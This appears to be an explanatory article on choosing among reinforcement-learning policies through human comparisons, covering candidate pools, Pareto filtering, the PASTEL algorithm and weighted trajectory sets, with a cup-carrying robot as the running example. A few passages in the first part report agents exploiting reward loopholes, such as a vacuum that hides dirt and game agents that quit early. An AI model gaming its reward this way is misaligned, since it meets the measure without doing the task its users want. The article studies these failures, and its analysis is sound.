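# Choosing among reinforcement-learning policies through human comparisons

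## What it means to choose a policy by comparison

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error how to act. It produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. Developers usually end up with more than one policy, because different settings, training times and definitions of success produce different policies, and they have to decide which one to use. The choice is easy if they have a score they trust. Otherwise, they can show people the behaviour of two policies, ask which is better, and repeat until one policy stands out.

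### Three ways to carry a full cup

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup from a kitchen counter to a table. The *state* is its situation at one moment, including where the arm is, how fast it is moving, how the liquid sits in the cup, and whether a chair is in the way. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as sending a command to its motors. Each action leads to a new state, partly by chance. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run from counter to table. A *clip* is a short stretch of a trajectory that someone watches and judges.

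To train the robot, a designer usually writes a *reward*, a number that the robot receives after each step. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give the usual definition, which includes a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

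Because chance plays a part, the same policy can produce different trajectories with different returns. Its *expected return* is the average of these returns, weighted by how likely each trajectory is. Standard reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Now let the robot have three policies. The fast one takes 10 seconds and slops 10 millilitres onto the floor every time. The gentle one takes 30 seconds and spills nothing. The varying one takes 12 seconds; in seven runs out of ten it spills nothing, and in the other three it loses 100 millilitres. The designer's reward takes away one point per second and a fixed number of points per millilitre. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

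| Policy | Time | Average spill | Return at 1 point per ml | Return at 3 points per ml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 s | 10 ml | −20 | −40 |
| Gentle | 30 s | 0 ml | −30 | −30 |
| Varying | 12 s | 30 ml | −42 | −102 |

With a penalty of one point per millilitre spilled, the fast policy scores best, but with a penalty of three points, the gentle policy does. The switch happens at exactly two points. Whether the penalty should be above or below two depends on the carpet and on how long the person at the table is willing to wait, not on any fact about robotics.

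### Why a written reward can pick the wrong policy

With the cup reward, the designer must decide how much weight to give each goal without knowing what the weights should be. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) calls this problem the multi-objective trade-off and lists three others. First, rewards can have loopholes. A robotic vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, rewards tend to include small amounts for progress, to guide the agent, and it is hard to balance this guidance against the goal. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, call for an infinite penalty. Classic algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and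 colleagues, 2023) adds cases from games, including agents that quit early to avoid losing points.

Specialists also struggle to set reward weights. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. The practitioners first watched 15 pairs of runs, each marked with an expert's preference. Five of them could then see the return their weights gave to every run. After about 50 adjustments per person, agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of trials on average. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's comparisons, and their agents reached 63% after about 44 adjustments. The size of the improvement is very uncertain because the groups are tiny and the standard errors are 20 and 18 percentage points. Still, 20% is a poor result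 for practitioners who were given the eight reward terms and only had to weight them.

A reward can also leave out things that people notice. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded runs and often gave different ratings to runs that scored about the same under the task's own reward. The paper interprets this as a sign that people care about things outside the reward. Some of the difference could equally come from inconsistent ratings.

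Comparing two options is much easier for a person than specifying a reward. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of route planning, where it is more natural to compare two routes than to assign weights of 3 to scenery, 2 to traffic and 1 to road surface. The person making the comparison, called the *rater*, also needs no skill at the task. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of robots, where nobody can easily demonstrate how one member should move, but an observer can often tell which of two behaviours gets closer to the goal.

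Scores are still a serious alternative to comparisons, though. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to pick the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants or language models. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be easier to collect than a comparison, and a few of them give a rough idea of an item's quality. But one person's thumbs-up may mean something different from another's, and ratings are bad at separating close candidates. Comparisons do that better, but a pool of 20 has 190 possible pairs, and comparing the two worst items gives little information about which is best. Goldberger and Rudi therefore suggest relying mainly on ratings early and comparisons late, an approach they have tested in simulation.

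### Choosing a policy and training one

People may collect comparisons of behaviour for either of two purposes, and the rater may not be able to tell which, because the question can be the same for both.

One use of human comparisons is to train a policy. Developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a learned formula that predicts which behaviour people prefer. Reinforcement learning then produces a policy that earns as much predicted reward as possible. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robots, and developers now use it on large language models.

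The other use of comparisons is to choose among policies that already exist or that a search is still producing. In *RoboArena* (2025), for example, an evaluator sets up a scene, gives the robot a task in words, runs policies without knowing which ones they are, and records a preference between two of them. These preferences are used to rank the policies. The two uses are harder to distinguish when new candidates appear as the answers come in, but even then the aim can be to choose a policy. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) say in *APRIL* that they want a competent policy and that an accurate estimate of the expert's taste is only a means to it.

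Reward learning and policy ranking share most of their components. Both need behaviour to show raters, a question to ask them, an assumption about how their answers relate to what they value, and a sensible way to pick the next pair. Muslimani and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model to learn rewards, and *RobotArena $\infty$* (2025) uses it to rank policies.

Training a policy and choosing among policies require the estimate to be right in different places. A reward model used for training must be accurate for any behaviour the training algorithm tries, including behaviour no rater has seen, and training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the model scores too highly. If the model rewards only dry floors, for example, the robot may learn to tip the drink into the sink before setting off, because an empty cup never spills. Choosing among the fast, gentle and varying policies can't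 create new bad behaviour, though the winner will still be poor if all three are. The choice only requires identifying the best of the three, so a large error about how bad the worst one is does no harm.

Researchers call this task *best-policy identification*. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures success by *simple regret*, which is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy finally picked. Simple regret can also be calculated from *utility*, a number for how much a rater values a policy or trajectory, which researchers infer from the rater's answers and never observe. For a household that minds each spilled millilitre three times as much as a second's wait, the gentle policy is best at −30, and picking the fast one, at −40, gives a simple regret of 10. *Cumulative regret* adds up the losses from every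 run made while learning. Simple regret is the natural measure in a laboratory, where spills during testing are easy to clean up and hardly matter, but cumulative regret is more relevant in someone's living room, where those spills do matter.

Wirth and colleagues note that ranking policies directly requires new human answers for every new pair, while an estimated utility function can score new behaviour without further answers. For this reason, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) distinguish their work in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* from selection out of a fixed set. Their participants each answered about 40 queries comparing hypothetical overall results of a transplant system, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery, rather than choosing which of two patients should go first. The team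 fitted a utility function to the answers and then optimised a new allocation policy for it. That policy achieved 0.95 of the best result possible in hindsight, against 0.66 for the current US policy. Both figures are measured with the fitted utility function, so their reliability depends on how well it represents the participants' preferences.

### Why behaviour is harder to judge than a text

The only practical way to judge a policy is to run it and watch. A policy may consist of thousands of numbers in a neural network, and as Akrour and colleagues point out, a small change in those numbers can change the behaviour enormously. A person therefore cannot compare two policies by reading them, as they could with two summaries of an article, which are complete on the page and stay the same each time they are reread.

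What makes a run good or bad may happen at any point in it. When a rater compares two runs in which a robot puts a cup on a table, they may prefer one because the other had a jerk near the start or a clumsy landing, and the preference alone does not reveal which. Working out which states or actions led to the preference is the *temporal credit assignment problem*. If the clip stops before the robot reaches the table, the rater cannot take the landing into account.

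The comparison also depends on where each run starts. If the fast policy starts with a half-full cup and the gentle policy with a brimming one, the fast policy may look tidier. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories from different initial states. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) avoids the difficulty by starting both runs from the same state, which requires a simulator or someone to refill the cup to the same level. Christiano and colleagues did not match the starting states. They acknowledged that this complicates the meaning of a person's answer, but they still trained good policies.

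Runs of the same policy also vary, so a single run can mislead. A rater who sees the varying policy once has a 70% chance of seeing a quick, clean delivery, better than anything the other two policies can do. After three runs, the chance that the rater has seen no spill is still about one in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Shao and colleagues give a more general example, with one policy that randomly produces good or bad trajectories and another that is always mediocre, and point out that comparing single trajectories cannot establish which policy the user prefers.

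More comparisons of single runs will not necessarily fix this. Wirth and colleagues describe a definition under which policy A beats policy B if, on average, raters prefer A's trajectories to B's. A rater who agrees with the designer's reward, with either penalty for spills, prefers the varying policy's run to the gentle policy's run 70% of the time, and to the fast policy's run 70% of the time. The varying policy therefore wins under this definition, even though it has the lowest expected return in both columns of the table. The rater has made no mistakes, but each answer records only which run was better and not by how much, so a flooded kitchen counts for no more than a few seconds' delay.

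The contrast with text is limited because a language model is itself a policy, and each reply is one sample from it. Agnihotri and colleagues observe that satisfaction with such a model often emerges only after several exchanges. Judging a single text is simpler because the question concerns only that text, not what the system might write next.

### The loop from candidates to decision

A typical project goes through these steps:

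1. Someone assembles the *candidate pool*, the set of policies on offer. In the kitchen these are the fast, gentle and varying policies.
2. The policies run, and the rater sees something of the result. It may be the live robot, a full recording, a clip or a summary in numbers.
3. The rater answers a *comparison query*, a question that shows behaviour from two or more policies and asks which is better. Some projects ask for more. RoboArena's evaluators also give a progress score from 0 to 100 and explain their preference in their own words.
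4. A *response model* turns the answer into evidence about the rater's utility. It is an assumed formula for the probability of each answer given that utility, and it leaves room for error, since a person who prefers the gentle policy will occasionally pick the other one.
5. A selection rule picks the next query. If the fast policy has already lost several times, gentle against varying is probably the more useful pair.
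6. Once the budget runs out, or one policy is far enough ahead, the organisers add up the answers and name a winner. *RobotArena $\infty$* does this by fitting one score per policy to all the answers that were not ties, then sorting the scores.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat many times. If a search is still generating policies, the answers also shape the next candidates in step 1. Mistakes in one step carry into later steps. For example, no response model can recover information about a spill that happened after the clip ended.

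Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to two independent papers from 2011. In one, by Akrour and colleagues, an expert ranks a robot's demonstrations. The other, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) by Cheng and colleagues, uses preferences between actions. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) notes that preference elicitation was already a well-known problem in statistical decision theory. In 2012 Wilson and colleagues introduced short paired runs, with a program in place of the human expert. Wirth and colleagues describe work from 2013 and 2014 in which Busa-Fekete and colleagues ranked whole policies against one another, the closest early precursor of policy choice. By 2017 Christiano and colleagues were using non-expert raters to train deep neural networks, and the field has since focused mainly on training language models.

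## Where the candidate policies come from

Comparisons can only find the best policy in the candidate pool, so the total loss has two parts:

best achievable − chosen = (best achievable − best in pool) + (best in pool − chosen)

Asking more questions can bring the chosen policy closer to the best one in the pool, but it can't add a better policy to the pool. Suppose a household minds each spilled millilitre twice as much as each second of waiting. The fast and gentle policies both score −30, and the varying one scores −72. A policy that took 18 seconds and spilled 5 millilitres would score −28, but if nobody has trained one, the household will end up at least 2 points below that score, whatever it answers.

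Developers have four main ways to build a pool of candidate policies. They can train policies separately, compute a set that covers a range of preferences, sample policies from a belief about what the rater wants, or generate new policies between questions.

### Policies trained separately

The simplest pool consists of policies that already exist, like the seven general-purpose robot policies that *RoboArena* ranks. Developers can also build a pool deliberately, in which case they need policies that behave differently. Successive versions of a single policy behave much alike, because each starts from the last.

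*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trained a new policy from scratch each time it updated its learned reward for a simulated four-legged robot, and compared the policies with one another. Each new policy also got a bonus for behaving in ways a rater could distinguish from earlier policies. A program acted as the rater and declined to answer when two policies were about equally far from the target posture. When the program was set to decline most often, the standard method, which compares runs of one policy, failed to reach the target within 2,000 queries. DAPPER's full method reached it with the fewest queries of any method tested. Without the bonus, training from scratch needed over three times as many queries, so variety only helps if the rater can say which of two policies is better.

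### Coverage sets

Sometimes developers know which objectives matter but not how much each one matters to the user. They can then describe each policy by its *value vector*, the list of its expected totals on the objectives, and discard policies that no plausible user would want. Here are the three cup-carrying policies with two new ones:

| Policy | Time | Average spill | Best when a spilled millilitre costs |
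|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 s | 10 ml | less than 1.6 s of waiting |
| Steady | 18 s | 5 ml | 1.6 to 2.4 s |
| Cautious | 26 s | 3 ml | never |
| Gentle | 30 s | 0 ml | more than 2.4 s |
| Varying | 12 s | 30 ml | never |

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The fast policy dominates the varying one because it is quicker and spills less on average. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, here all except the varying one. Removing that policy requires no human comparisons and cuts the possible pairs from ten to six.

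The cautious policy is on the Pareto front, but it can still drop out if utility is a weighted sum of the objectives:

u = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1

Here V₁ is minus the time and V₂ is minus the spill, so higher values are better. The cautious policy beats the gentle one only if a millilitre of spill counts as less than 1.33 seconds, and beats the steady one only if it counts as more than 4 seconds, so it can't beat both under the same weights. A *convex coverage set* contains, for every choice of weights, at least one policy with the highest weighted sum. In this example it consists of the fast, steady and gentle policies, which leaves three pairs to compare.

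The weighted sum is less restrictive if policies can be mixed at random. If the robot tosses a coin before each run to choose between the steady and gentle policies, it averages 24 seconds and 2.5 millilitres, which beats the cautious policy on both measures. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that with such mixtures, a convex coverage set is enough for any utility that rises with every objective. But it notes that people may reject a mixture, as patients probably would if a doctor picked their medicine at random.

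All of this assumes that users care about averages. *A Practical Guide* distinguishes that case from the one where each run has its own utility. Suppose a spill of any size means fetching the mop, which is as bad as waiting 40 seconds. The fast policy now scores −50 and the gentle one −30. The varying policy scores −24 because it needs the mop in only three runs out of ten, so it is the best choice for this household even though it was eliminated first.

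Which set to compute depends on what the developers are willing to assume about users. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts an axiomatic approach, which computes the Pareto front, with a more common utility-based approach, which keeps only policies that are best under at least one utility function considered possible. Either way, the user then chooses from the set. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) limit the questions to policies in the computed set. Showing unachievable options would waste the user's time and could raise false hopes.

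On realistic tasks, the computed front is approximate and can have gaps. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) looks for the largest gaps and fine-tunes nearby policies to fill them. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) avoids training a separate policy for each set of weights, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Instead, it trains one navigation policy that takes the weights as an input, using random weights during training, so the candidate pool is every possible setting of the weights. The weight might be all on speed for a user in a hurry, or mostly on avoiding collisions for a user with a sleeping child.

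Someone still has to name the objectives because, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), comparisons alone leave unknown objectives ambiguous. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets more information by collecting preferences under stated weights on the objectives. It proves that, under its assumptions, doing this for all weights recovers the entire convex front.

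### Sampling from a belief

Another approach starts with a probability distribution over what the rater might want, updates it after every answer, and uses random draws from it to choose candidates. Suppose the developers are unsure how many seconds of delay the household considers as bad as a spilled millilitre. They think there is a 50% chance that the number is below 1.6, a 30% chance that it is between 1.6 and 2.4, and a 20% chance that it is above 2.4. If they draw a number at random from this distribution and take the best policy for it, they will get the fast policy half the time, the steady one 30% of the time and the gentle one 20%.

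*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws one guess about the utility and another about how actions change the state, then computes the best policy for that combination. The chance of drawing a policy therefore equals the current estimate of the probability that it is the best. Agnihotri and colleagues also compute two policies per round from such draws, but their initial belief is based on an existing set of comparisons. Candidates vary a lot early on and become more alike as the belief narrows.

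Wilson and colleagues keep a belief about the parameters of the target policy, without modeling a utility. They assume that the expert has this policy in mind and prefers whichever run is closer to what that policy would have done. In all these methods, a policy with zero probability in the starting belief will never become a candidate.

### Generating policies between questions

A search can also produce new candidates in response to the answers. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues show the expert one new policy per round and ask whether it beats the best so far. The method searches over the weights of a small neural network, but it estimates the expert's preferences from behaviour, measured as the share of each run that the agent spends in various clusters of similar sensor and motor readings. On two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing cancer drug doses, *APRIL*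 needed about 15 rankings, supplied by a program, to match a method that learned from an expert demonstration.

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, apply the idea to policies that people can read. Their algorithm, PASTEL, searches over decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple tests such as "is the pole leaning left?". It works as follows:

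1. A neural network learns the task by ordinary reinforcement learning. The algorithm trains decision trees of various depths to imitate it, and these form the starting pool.
2. It reduces every tree to a *feature vector* of four numbers: the reward the tree earns, its depth, its number of leaves, and a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the tree uses a particular input.
3. It assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of these features, and keeps an ensemble of several guesses at the weights.
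4. It removes trees that another tree dominates on the features.
5. It picks a pair of the remaining trees and asks the user which is better.
6. It adjusts every guess to fit the answer.
7. For each guess, an evolutionary search breeds new trees that score well under that guess, and these join the pool. Steps 4 to 7 then repeat.
8. When the questions run out, the guesses vote on which tree to recommend.

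The adjustment in step 6 is

θ ← θ + α(o − σ(θ·d))d

where θ is a guess at the weights, d is the first tree's features minus the second's, and α sets the step size. The answer o is 1 if the user picked the first tree and 0 otherwise, and σ(θ·d) is the predicted chance of picking it. Suppose a guess gives weight 0.5 to reward and 0.5 to simplicity, and the first tree is 0.4 better on reward but 0.4 worse on simplicity. The predicted chance is one half. With α = 1, the weights become (0.7, 0.3) if the user picks the first tree and (0.3, 0.7) if they pick the second.

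Step 5 uses these hypothetical adjustments to choose the question. For each pair, the algorithm calculates where each possible answer would move each guess, then measures the cosine of the angle between the two results. It picks the pair with the lowest average cosine, whose answers would pull the guesses in the most different directions. In the example, the cosine is 0.72. If the first tree were 0.4 better on both features, either answer would leave the two weights equal and the cosine would be 1, so asking the question would provide no information about the trade-off. Milani and colleagues interpret a low cosine as a sign of uncertainty about the answer. The formula also favours pairs with large feature differences, so leaf counts, which can reach 1,024, would outweigh a yes-or-no feature unless someone rescales them.

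The evolutionary search in step 7 picks high-scoring trees as parents, swaps branches between them, and makes random changes. A change can replace a single test, rebuild a branch by imitation, or cut a branch down to a single action.

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, with 20 questions, and on PotholeWorld, where it changes lanes to avoid potholes, with 40. No people took part. A program answered according to one of 35 sets of weights, with some randomness. The score is the recommended tree's utility under the true weights, scaled so that 0 and 1 are roughly the worst and best that the same evolutionary search can find when it has those weights. PASTEL beat both baselines on both tasks. One baseline, VIPER, picks the tree with the highest reward and ignores preferences. The other keeps the current winner and compares it with random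 challengers. The paper also removed parts of PASTEL one at a time:

| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Starting pool only, no new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, new trees afterwards | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| No Pareto filter | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Random pairs instead of the cosine rule | 0.971 | 0.988 |

On CartPole, choosing only from the starting pool lowers the score by a tenth of the scale, which shows the limit of a fixed pool. More surprisingly, in the PotholeWorld column, asking every question about the starting pool and then choosing from it gives 0.935, while asking the same number of questions and then breeding new trees gives only 0.716. The starting trees were probably too poor to teach the algorithm the right weights, so the search optimised the wrong ones. New candidates can be better than any in the starting pool,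 but they also expose the choice to errors that a fixed pool would have limited. The cosine rule made almost no difference.

The paper's claim that PASTEL tolerates noisy answers is harder to assess. The paper labels its three noise settings easy, medium and hard, but in its formula the "hard" setting makes the answers *more* consistent.

### When a feature is missing

PASTEL assumes that its features capture everything about a policy that the user cares about. The experiments couldn't test this, because the simulated user judged trees by the same four features and the same kind of weighted sum that the algorithm uses. A real user of PotholeWorld might dislike a car that swerves between lanes. If the swerving trees happened to have more leaves, PASTEL would learn to penalize leaves and produce smaller trees, which might swerve just as much.

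If an objective is left out, a Pareto filter can permanently remove the policy a person would prefer. Suppose a baby is asleep in the next room and the varying cup policy is the only quiet one. If only time and spill are recorded, the filter removes that policy because the fast policy dominates it. Nobody ever sees the removed policy, so no answer can bring it back. If noise were a third objective, the fast policy would no longer dominate it.

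Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how a feature missing from the reward model affects a simulated robot that feeds a patient. They learned a reward from computer-generated preferences and trained a policy on it. The robot succeeded in 97.3% of trials when the reward model had information about the food. Without that information, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth after spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time when it could not observe the same information, so the fault lay in the learned reward.

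This is a harsher test than choosing from a fixed pool, and closer to what happens when a search generates new policies. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a theoretical version, with conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective indefinitely makes utility arbitrarily low.

Adding as many features as possible can also cause problems. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, Tien and colleagues found that performance got steadily worse as they included more irrelevant features, such as joint speeds. The learned reward favoured an arm that folded up and spun. On an itch-scratching task, the reward model failed despite having all the raw information it needed, until the researchers added a feature that directly recorded whether a scratch had happened.

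*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) checks whether *any* weighting of the features on the robot's list explains what a person did, instead of just finding the weighting that fits best. This check can warn developers that the list is too short, though they still have to work out what to add. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) aims its comparisons at features whose importance earlier human input left unclear, but those features have to be on the list already.

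## What the rater is shown

Since nobody can judge a policy by reading it, someone has to decide what the rater will look at instead. Take the varying cup policy, which is quick and usually dry but floods the floor in three runs out of ten. The rater might see any of these:

| Form | What the rater sees of the varying policy |
|---|---|
| Whole run | One delivery from start to finish, with a 30% chance that it includes a flood |
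| Short clip | A second or two of carrying, probably with no spill in it |
| Weighted set of runs | A clean delivery marked 70% and a flood marked 30% |
| Summary of chosen moments | The tight turn past the chair, and the cup touching the table |
| Numbers | 12 seconds, 30 millilitres on average |

The form in which raters see the policies can change which one they prefer. Raters comparing the varying policy with the gentle policy, which is slow and dry, would probably prefer the varying one if they watched the clip and the gentle one if they read the numbers.

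### From whole runs to short clips

In the early work of Akrour and colleagues, the expert judged whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues took up Wilson and colleagues' idea of shorter runs and in 2017 showed people clips of one to two seconds. Their contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and they estimated that judging whole trajectories would have taken about ten times as much human time per answer. Each of their experiments with people used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of rater time. By that estimate, the same number of answers about whole trajectories would have taken roughly 5 to 50 hours.

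Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Raters took almost as long to compare clips shorter than one to two seconds, so cutting clips below that length meant the model learned less for nearly the same rating time. On the simulated robots, single frames worked much worse than clips. In the Atari games, raters often found longer clips easier to compare because they could see what was going on.

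Clips save time because they show only part of a run, but they can leave out important events or context. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on human answers to play the Atari game Qbert, and it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the kitchen, a 1.5-second clip covers an eighth of a 12-second run. If the flood takes only an instant, a random clip from the varying policy shows it less than 4% of the time.

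This matters more for choosing a policy than for training one. A reward model can learn from one clip that spilling is bad and from another that slowness is bad, then add up both penalties over a whole run. But if the organisers count how many clips each policy wins, the varying policy will look excellent, because it moves quickly and spills nothing in nearly all its clips.

### Where the runs start

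Resetting a real robot's surroundings so that both runs start alike is slow. Liu, Datta and colleagues avoid this in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) by training a neural network to predict how the robot's actions change its state. The network can then simulate many action sequences from one starting point, and the rater compares the predicted runs. The robot never has to carry out the bad sequences. The method keeps some poor sequences as well as the best, because people give unreliable answers when two runs look almost the same.

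In a simple simulated maze, this method reached a 100% success rate after 30 training runs, while a standard method without a prediction network needed 200. Both used 60 comparisons, which a program answered without mistakes. But the prediction network had first needed 1,000 runs of its own, against 150 for the standard method's warm-up, so the total was about three times higher. The approach saves robot time only if the same network serves many users, as Liu and colleagues suggest. It also adds a new source of error, because if the network mispredicts how the liquid sloshes, the rater will be comparing spills that would never happen.

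A shared start also makes the comparison fair only for that start. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how much the choice of start matters, with 280 people and a game in which an agent collects coloured balls and avoids lava. In each of five rounds, a participant corrected the agent's moves on one board. A program then proposed whichever of six previously trained policies best matched the corrections. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose one. Some of them watched the policies on the board they had just corrected, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

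When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, only 42.0% of choices in the same-board group were right, which is below chance, compared with 72.7% in the group that saw the most contrasting board. When the update was an improvement, the same-board group was better at judging its own board, with 89.8% of choices right for that board against 77.7% in the contrast group. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so people did not seem to notice when theirs were less useful.

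The program found the most contrasting board by calculating each policy's true score, and the participants knew the scoring rules. This makes the method difficult to copy, because developers who had such a score wouldn't need raters.

### Why single runs can't settle it

A rater who compares whole runs from well-chosen starts may still fail to identify the better policy. Shao and colleagues give the example of an erratic policy and a mediocre one. Suppose half of the erratic policy's runs are worth 10 to the rater and half are worth 0, while every run of the mediocre policy is worth 4. The erratic policy is better on average, by 5 to 4, but the rater, comparing one run of each, prefers it half the time.

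If policy B improves so that every run is worth 6, it becomes the better policy, but the rater still prefers A half the time. The answers follow the same pattern in both cases, so even a million of them wouldn't show which case is real. If the rater made more mistakes on close calls, the answers would differ slightly between the two cases, because 6 is closer to 10 than 4 is. But any conclusion drawn from that difference would depend on having the right theory of the rater's mistakes.

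The obvious remedy is to show several runs of each policy at once, and there is some evidence that people can work with groups of runs. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes giving feedback with a group display and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. Policies trained on the group feedback earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce seven or more wins out of ten about 17% of the time. The study measured how well the feedback trained a policy, not whether seeing a group of runs helps a person judge how much a policy varies.

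### Weighted sets of runs

Shao and colleagues propose showing the rater a small set of runs, each with a percentage attached. Their example is a trip to the airport. Driving takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and 3 hours the other 10%, because of accidents, while the subway always takes an hour. Driving is faster on average, at 54 minutes, but plenty of people with a flight to catch would take the subway.

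A *weighted trajectory set* has three properties:

- The weights are not negative and add up to 1.
- The policy could really produce every run in the set.
- The weighted average of the runs' totals equals the policy's value vector exactly.

For k objectives, matching a policy's average never takes more than k + 1 weighted runs. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, which says that if a point in k-dimensional space is a weighted average of other points, it is a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. With two objectives, each possible run is a dot on a chart of time against spill, and the policy's average lies inside the polygon that encloses the dots. This polygon can be divided into triangles with dots at their corners, so the average must fall inside one of the triangles or on its edge. The three runs at that triangle's corners, suitably weighted, have the same average as the policy.

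The general proof is also a recipe for shrinking a set that is too large. Take k + 2 runs with totals μᵢ and weights pᵢ, and find numbers cᵢ, not all zero, such that

Σcᵢ = 0 and Σcᵢμᵢ = 0

Such numbers always exist, because these are k + 1 equations with k + 2 unknowns. Changing every weight from pᵢ to pᵢ − tcᵢ keeps the sum of the weights at 1 and leaves the average unchanged for any t. As t increases from zero, one of the weights eventually reaches zero, and that run can be dropped. Repeating this reduces any finite set to k + 1 runs.

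The trouble is the size of the starting set. With 10 states and 20 steps, there could be 10²⁰ possible runs. Shao and colleagues therefore build the runs up gradually, in a method they call expanding and compressing:

1. List the states the policy can reach in one step, with their probabilities. Give each partial run a score on every objective, made up of the total so far plus the expected total for the rest of the run.
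2. Compress the list to k + 1 partial runs with the recipe above.
3. Extend each remaining partial run by every state that could come next, multiplying its weight by the probability of that state.
4. Compress again, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the runs are complete.

With two objectives and 10 states, the list never has more than 30 entries.

The steady cup policy, which averages 18 seconds and 5 millilitres, can serve as an example. Suppose its trip has two stages, crossing the room and putting down the cup. During the crossing, a chair may be in the way, which costs 10 seconds, and the cup may end up tilted. A tilted cup spills 20 millilitres half the time when the robot puts it down, and a level cup never spills. After the first stage, the list looks like this:

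| After crossing | Expected total time | Expected total spill | Probability | Weight after compressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chair, level cup | 14 s | 0 ml | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| No chair, tilted cup | 14 s | 10 ml | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chair, level cup | 24 s | 0 ml | 0.1 | 0 |
| Chair, tilted cup | 24 s | 10 ml | 0.3 | 0.4 |

There are four partial runs and only three places. Moving 0.1 from each of the two middle rows to the rows above and below leaves the averages at 18 seconds and 5 millilitres and empties the third row. Extending the other three rows by the second stage gives five complete runs, since each tilted cup either spills or doesn't. Compressing those five gives the set that the rater sees:

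- 60%: 14 seconds, no spill
- 15%: 24 seconds, no spill
- 25%: 24 seconds, 20 millilitres spilled

These percentages only have to match the policy's averages, so they aren't the real frequencies of the outcomes. The steady policy is both slow and messy in 15% of its runs, but the set shows 25%. It is quick and messy in another 10%, which the set omits. Matching the averages is enough if the rater's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, as Shao and colleagues assume. But a household that can tolerate a delay or a spill but not both on the same trip would get a misleadingly bad impression of this policy.

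The method also needs the probability of every change of state. These probabilities are available in a simulator, but someone has to estimate them in a kitchen. Shao and colleagues prove that, given these probabilities, a search using such sets finds a nearly optimal policy for the user. They suggest that people could manage these comparisons, but their results are theorems and they report no trial with human raters.

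### Rare failures and stated probabilities

A random sample of runs would be much simpler to produce, and its percentages would be honest. Shao and colleagues reject it because it tends to miss rare events. Suppose a policy crashes in 1% of its runs, and the rater watches 20 randomly chosen clips, each from a different run and long enough to include any crash. The chance of seeing no crash at all is

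0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

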